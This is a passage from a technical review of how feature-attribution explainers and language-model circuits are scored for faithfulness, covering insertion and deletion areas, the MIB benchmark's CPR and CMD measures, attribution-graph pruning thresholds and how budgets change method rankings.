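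Another problem arises when an explainer returns a mask that marks each part of the input as relevant or irrelevant, instead of ranking every part. *Disentangling Where and When* (2026), which explains classifiers of video clips, proves that the insertion area then favours larger masks, under conditions that real explainers rarely meet exactly. Suppose a small mask lies inside a larger one and both rank the shared parts identically. The insertion curves coincide until the small mask is used up. After that, the larger mask still adds relevant parts, while the smaller one adds the remaining parts in arbitrary order. The paper finds no such advantage in the deletion area. The larger mask arguably deserves a higher score for identifying more of the relevant parts, but not when the user asked for a short explanation.

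Andrei Kapishnikov and colleagues replaced the feature count with an estimate of the image's information content in 2019, when they introduced XRAI, an explainer that scores image regions. They started from a blurred image and restored the most important parts first. At each step, they compressed the partly restored image and used the file size as the estimate. They then plotted the classifier's accuracy, or its probability for the original class, against this estimate.

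The pixel axis and the information axis can rank explanations differently. Suppose two explanations each restore 10% of the pixels and raise the probability to 0.60. One restores a single compact region, and the file reaches 15% of its original size. The other restores isolated dots, which compress badly, and the file reaches 30%. They tie on the pixel axis, but the compact explanation scores better on the information axis because it reaches the same probability with less information. This is sensible if scattered dots reveal outlines and textures across the whole image.

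But file size measures how hard an image is to compress, which may have little to do with what a classifier can use. For example, a patch of grass can take up more space than a face. The result may also depend on the compression format, and two explainers may have restored very different numbers of pixels at the same file size. Plotting scores against both file size and the number of restored pixels would show whether the choice of axis affects the results.

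### Explainers trained on the areas

If a benchmark ranks explainers by an area, developers can train explainers to do well on it. Ra-NEM, the explainer from *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, learns from randomly drawn budgets, six for each image in a training batch, so it doesn't specialise in one number of features. Its insertion area minus its deletion area averaged 0.494 across four image classifiers, compared with 0.422 for RISE, an explainer based on random masks. Ra-NEM came first on three classifiers and fifth on the other.

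The explainer also kept its lead in a further test on one classifier, whether features were replaced with noise, zeros or blurring. However, it had been trained with the same three replacements. A test with a replacement not used in training, such as inpainting, would be more convincing.

*Learn to Rank* (2026) trains an explainer on evenly spaced budgets. Results improved as the number of budgets rose from 4 to 16, but hardly improved from 16 to 32. The paper acknowledges that the two areas are only proxies for explanation quality.

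Kavak and Wachinger object to the explainer DiffIG because its developers trained its guidance on the same insertion and deletion score they used to evaluate it. They add that DiffIG keeps 96% to 99% of its best score without the guidance. If so, training on the score contributed little, and the gains came mainly from averaging over many paths.

### What readers need to recompute a ranking

If a paper gives each explainer's score at every level, readers can weight the levels however they like. The earlier finding that only SmoothGrad changed places on SwinT was possible because Cai and colleagues published scores for all nine budgets. Tropeano and colleagues plot their five levels separately and report a similar pattern at each, which is more informative than the average alone.

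Levels between the published ones add limited uncertainty if the drop never decreases as the evaluator removes more features, because the drop at each must then lie between the values at the two neighbouring published levels. The area from 1% to 50%, divided by the width of that range, is then between 0.62 and 0.67 for P and between 0.71 and 0.85 for Q, so five levels are enough to show that Q has the larger area. If the output runs from 0 to 1, ten equal intervals determine the area of such a curve to within 0.05. Random levels are much less efficient, since the bound in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* requires about 185 of them to come within 0.1 with 95% probability. However, that bound also covers curves that rise and fall, for which the guarantee for evenly spaced levels fails.

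Readers can't test a cumulative-importance threshold from average curves alone, because the threshold selects a different number of features for each input. They would need the sorted importance scores and the model's outputs after each removal, for every input and explainer. With these, they could apply a fixed count, a fixed share or any value of τ without running the model again. For 1,000 texts of 100 words and ten explainers, that is about two million numbers, which fit in a small file.

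The lists are usable only if the paper also gives:

- the unit of removal, the replacement value and the rule for breaking ties
- whether the ranking uses signed or absolute scores
- how the software rounds percentages, and whether the average includes a level with nothing removed
- the same outputs for random rankings
- the output for a blank input, and the predicted class after each removal if readers are to apply a rule based on class changes.

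Current guidance doesn't require this much. The summary of Sarpong and Commey's ten-item checklist for attribution studies lists feature size, reference values and the faithfulness metric, but not the budgets at which the metric was computed.

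## Choosing how many internal components to remove in language models

Some explanations name parts of the model instead of parts of the input. A circuit is a set of internal components, or connections between them, that researchers believe produces a particular behaviour. In a language model, the components are typically attention heads, which move information between words, and MLPs, which process each word's vector separately. In a retention test, evaluators disable everything outside the circuit, and in a deletion test they disable the circuit itself. The budget is the size of the circuit, often given as a share of the model's connections.

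Internal components are harder to rank than words. A ten-word review has only ten words to rank, while even a short prompt can involve millions of connections. When one component is removed, others may compensate for it, and a component can also affect the output through many intermediate steps.

### Scoring circuits at ten sizes

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which compares methods for finding circuits. In one of its tasks, a model must complete sentences such as "Anna and Tom went to the shop, and Tom gave a book to" with the right name. The other tasks are arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about colours and school science questions. To disable a connection, the evaluator replaces the value it carries with the value it carries on a similar prompt, for example one in which a third person gives the book.

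Let m be the model's preference for the correct answer over an alternative, measured as the difference between their raw scores. The faithfulness of a circuit C is

f(C) = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(N) − m(∅)],

where N is the full model and ∅ is the model with every component disabled. A circuit that recovers none of the preference scores 0, and one that matches the full model scores 1.

Mueller and colleagues did not want a single cutoff to affect the comparison, so they compute f for circuits with at most 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of the connections. They summarise the curve in two ways, with k as the share of connections kept:

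CPR (circuit performance ratio) = ∫₀¹ f(C_k) dk

CMD (circuit-model distance) = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(C_k)| dk

A higher CPR is better. It can exceed 1, because a circuit without the components that work against the correct answer can outperform the full model. CMD measures how closely the circuit matches the full model, and 0 is best. Mueller and colleagues select connections by signed score for CPR and by absolute score for CMD.

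These are some of their results, with CPR first and CMD second:

| Method | GPT-2, names | Qwen-2.5, names | Llama-3.1, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact patching | 2.30 / 0.02 | 1.21 / 0.49 | – |
| EAP | 1.20 / 0.03 | 0.26 / 0.15 | 1.00 / 0.09 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 1.85 / 0.03 | 1.63 / 0.02 | 1.05 / 0.14 |
| NAP-IG | 0.76 / 0.27 | 0.29 / 0.20 | 1.87 / 0.33 |
| UGS | 0.97 / 0.03 | 0.98 / 0.03 | – |
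| Random scores | 0.25 / 0.75 | 0.28 / 0.72 | 0.26 / 0.74 |

Exact patching replaces the value of one connection at a time and measures the change in m. EAP estimates that change from a gradient, and EAP-IG averages the gradient over several points between the two prompts. NAP-IG does the same for individual neurons instead of connections, and UGS learns which connections to keep.

EAP-IG-inputs did best on average, but CPR and CMD can disagree sharply. On the multiple-choice questions, NAP-IG has the highest CPR in the table and the worst CMD apart from random scores. For Qwen, selecting connections by EAP's signed scores did no better than random, although selecting them by the scores' absolute value worked fairly well.

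In a small model trained to contain a known circuit, exact patching was worse than random scores at telling the circuit's connections from the rest. This may be partly because Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer examples, since it is slow. They also point out that it measures each connection separately, so it can miss the effect of removing several together.

#### Large circuits dominate the score

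Mueller and colleagues compute both areas with the trapezoid rule, which again gives more weight to the large circuit sizes because they are more widely spaced. The 50% circuit gets 40% of the weight, the full model 25% and the 20% circuit 20%. The five smallest sizes, from 0.1% to 2%, together get only 3.4%.

A method whose circuits recover nothing up to 2% and match the model perfectly from 5% would therefore get a CMD of 0.034. Three methods in the table score 0.03 on GPT-2, and we can't tell from that score alone whether any of their 1% circuits work. This is a serious drawback when the goal is a circuit small enough to understand.

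The weights also explain the random circuits' scores. A method whose circuits recover nothing at any size up to 50% still gets a CPR of 0.25 and a CMD of 0.75, because the curve ends at the full model.

*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) also criticizes CMD for penalizing methods that correctly identify components that push the model away from the right answer. These methods give such components large absolute scores, so the components enter the circuit early and lower f, which makes CMD worse.

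Both measures use retention. Mueller and colleagues doubt that deletion is a good test of whether a circuit is complete, since removing only part of a circuit can ruin performance. The results in *Query Circuits* (2025), which looks for circuits behind answers to individual questions, support this doubt. Retention separated the methods, but faithfulness after deletion was uniformly low.

#### Selecting and counting connections

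Even when the circuit's size is fixed, the scores don't fully determine which connections it includes. The top-scored connections may not form a path from input to output. In that case, the evaluator can instead build the circuit outwards from the output.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition that used the same benchmark. One team discarded connections whose scores changed sign between samples of the data. It then filled a fixed share of the circuit with the connections that had the highest positive scores and chose the rest by absolute score. For Llama-3.1, the team's method had a CPR of 2.39 on the names task, compared with 2.08 for EAP-IG-inputs, but its CMD on the multiple-choice questions was much worse (0.45 against 0.14).

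The unit used to measure size also matters, as it did with words and longer spans. MIB measures size in connections. Including a whole component counts as including all of its outgoing connections, and including part of it counts as the same fraction of them. For example, if a component has 1,000 neurons and 200 outgoing connections, keeping ten of its neurons counts as two connections. Mueller and colleagues suspect that methods like NAP-IG usually do poorly because each component they include takes up so many of the allowed connections.

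*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) notes that many studies keep every outgoing connection of any component that has at least one connection in the circuit. The evaluation therefore includes connections outside the circuit, which can make even an incomplete circuit look nearly faithful.

### Pruning attribution graphs by cumulative influence

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) use a cumulative threshold instead of a range of sizes. They replace a language model's MLPs with a transcoder, a network trained to imitate them using many units, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers usually call these units "features", but they are not parts of the input. For each prompt, they draw an attribution graph whose nodes are the active units, the input tokens, the transcoder's errors and the likely next tokens. Each edge shows the direct effect of one node on another.

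They then prune the graph as follows:

1. Take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges entering each node so that they add up to 1. Call the resulting matrix A.
2. Add up the strengths of all direct and indirect paths between nodes: B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I.
3. Compute each node's influence, which is the total strength of its paths to the likely next tokens, weighted by their probabilities.
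4. Keep the most influential nodes, up to 80% of the total influence.
5. Recompute the influence on the remaining graph. Score each edge by its rescaled weight times the influence of the node it enters, and keep the top edges that hold 98% of the total score.

Suppose the output gets 60% of its input from unit 1 and 40% from unit 2. Unit 1 gets all its input from unit 3, and unit 2 gets half from unit 3 and half from unit 4. Unit 3 has no direct effect on the output but has the most influence, 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. Units 1, 2 and 4 have influences of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2.

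These scores add up to 2.0, although the inputs to the output add up to 1, because the method counts the same signal at every unit it passes through. Keeping 80% of the influence therefore doesn't mean keeping 80% of the output. The total also depends on how the transcoder divides the computation. In one example, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps with a transcoder whose units write to several layers, and 3.7 with a separate transcoder for each layer.

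The published pseudocode differs slightly from the cumulative rule given earlier. It keeps nodes only while the running share is at most 80%, so in the example it keeps units 3 and 1 (70%), whereas the earlier rule also keeps unit 2 (90%). This one-node difference hardly matters in a graph with hundreds of nodes.

#### How the threshold changes the graph

Ameisen and colleagues call their thresholds arbitrary. They chose them by hand to keep the important paths while making the graph small enough to read. For a prompt that asks the model to complete an acronym, they report four node thresholds. Completeness measures how much of the input to important nodes the graph accounts for, with pruned nodes counted as errors:

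| Node threshold | Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |
| 0.80 | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |

Raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.80 adds 28 nodes and increases completeness by 0.12, while raising it from 0.90 to 0.95 adds 99 nodes and increases completeness by only 0.04. This again reflects the long tail of small scores, at least for this one prompt.

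Later papers don't share a default threshold. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses thresholds of 80% for nodes and 98% for edges, while *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) uses 95% for nodes. On the acronym graph, raising the node threshold from 80% to 95% would increase the number of nodes kept from 55 to 236.

Completeness is calculated from the graph, without removing anything from the language model. Ameisen and colleagues ran removal tests only on one unit at a time. Over 20 prompts, a unit's influence predicted the effect of its removal on the output better than its direct edges or activation did. The influence of one unit on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. These results are good evidence that the influence scores are meaningful, but they don't establish that the nodes kept at 80% would together reproduce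 the model's output.

### Testing the top 30 units in image generators

In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) apply the same kind of pruning to text-to-image models. Each of their graphs explains the activity of one unit in either the image or the text part of the model. They apply the 80% and 98% thresholds separately to the sources in each part.

Pruning reduces the median graph size from 10,356 nodes to 310 for image units, and from 4,092 to 493 for text units. Mazur and colleagues attribute the larger pruned graphs for text units to influence being spread more evenly among those units, so that more of them are needed to reach 80%.

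The number of nodes also depends on how much of the graph researchers build before pruning. Computing every edge would take too long, so a program explores the most promising units first, up to a set limit. An 80% threshold therefore means 80% of the influence found by that point. When Mazur and colleagues raised the limit from 500 to 1,500 units, the average pruned graph grew from 317 to 652 nodes at the same thresholds.

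The graphs were checked against the original model by removing, one at a time, the 30 units with the most influence on other units and measuring the change in each of the other 29. The average rank correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.68 for image graphs and 0.55 for text graphs. The 30 units were chosen from the graph before pruning, so the test uses a fixed count and gives little evidence about the hundreds of weaker nodes that the threshold keeps.

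In another experiment, Mazur and colleagues compared different ways of choosing the same number of units to suppress. Image generators tend to draw a "white stop sign" in red. Suppressing one unit for red gave the requested colour in 56.2% of images, and suppressing three more units chosen from the graph raised this to 82.1%. For comparison, they also chose the three extra units in other ways.

Units that are often active with the red unit did almost as well as those chosen using the graph (76.7%, not a significant difference), but destroyed the object in 21.7% of images, compared with 13.8% for the graph's units. Units chosen by contrast with a neutral prompt gave the requested colour in only 23.3% of images. Much of the gain over a single unit was therefore not specific to the graph, though not every set of three added units produced it. The intervention multiplied activations by −80, which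 is a far stronger change than removal.

### Method rankings at 50, 100 and 200 units

Chen, He and Mesgarani (2026), in *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate*, test directly whether the ranking of methods depends on the budget. They keep the K highest-scored transcoder units for each prompt and measure how far the model's next-token probabilities move from the original ones (lower is better). For Gemma-2 2B on the names task, they obtained these results:

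| Method | K = 50 | K = 100 | K = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patching one unit at a time | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Gradient scores with pair effects | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.52 |
| Relevance propagation | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| Gradient scores | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.52 |
| Size of activation | 1.29 | 1.25 | 1.18 |

Patching ranks first at 50 units, by a negligible margin, but fourth at 200, where the gap is large. It falls from first or second place (counting ties) to fourth in all four combinations of two models and two tasks.

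Chen and colleagues trace this to redundancy. Removing a single unit usually has no effect because other units compensate for it, so patching gives most units a score of zero. The ranking among those units is probably close to arbitrary.

Their own method looks for units that matter only in combination. For units near the cutoff, it compares the effect of a pair with the sum of the two separate effects:

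synergy(b, c) = M({b, c}) − M({b}) − M({c}),

where M is the amount of behaviour recovered. It tests each candidate b with eight units c that are already selected and moves it up the ranking if the typical synergy is positive. On the names task, 50 units chosen this way did about as well as 75 chosen by the other methods. By K = 200 the advantage over plain gradient scores had almost disappeared, and the leading methods converge at 400 units and above.

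Chen and colleagues focus on budgets of up to 200 units because people struggle to understand larger circuits. Even their best selection recovered only 30% of Llama-3.2 1B's preference for the right name with 50 units, and 43% with 200. The 55-node acronym graph had a completeness of 0.70. These results aren't directly comparable because they come from different models and prompts, but the gap is a reason not to read completeness as a retention score.

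### Different rankings at the same size

Even when two circuits are the same size, the worse one can score higher on faithfulness. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, compared pairs of same-sized circuits that four discovery methods had found in language models. They called a circuit better if it gave the same answers as the full model more often on new prompts. The worse circuit scored higher on faithfulness, measured by the distance between output probabilities, in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method.

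The replacement values again made a large difference. Geng and colleagues created more pairs of circuits by swapping some connections in a known circuit for others. On a task where the model must give a later year than the one in the prompt, the worse circuit had the better faithfulness score in 4.4% of pairs when the replacements came from other prompts and in 53.4% when they were zeros. However, the test of which circuit was better always used replacements from other prompts, so part of the increase may reflect a mismatch between the two tests.

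That problem doesn't affect the figures of 13.2% to 24.4%, because both tests used values from other prompts. But the figures compare two different measures, and a small shift in probability can change an answer while a larger shift elsewhere leaves it the same. Geng and colleagues also found evidence that the altered surroundings of a circuit contribute to the errors. Restoring selected signals from the intact model reversed 96 of 100 persistent errors they had chosen for this test.
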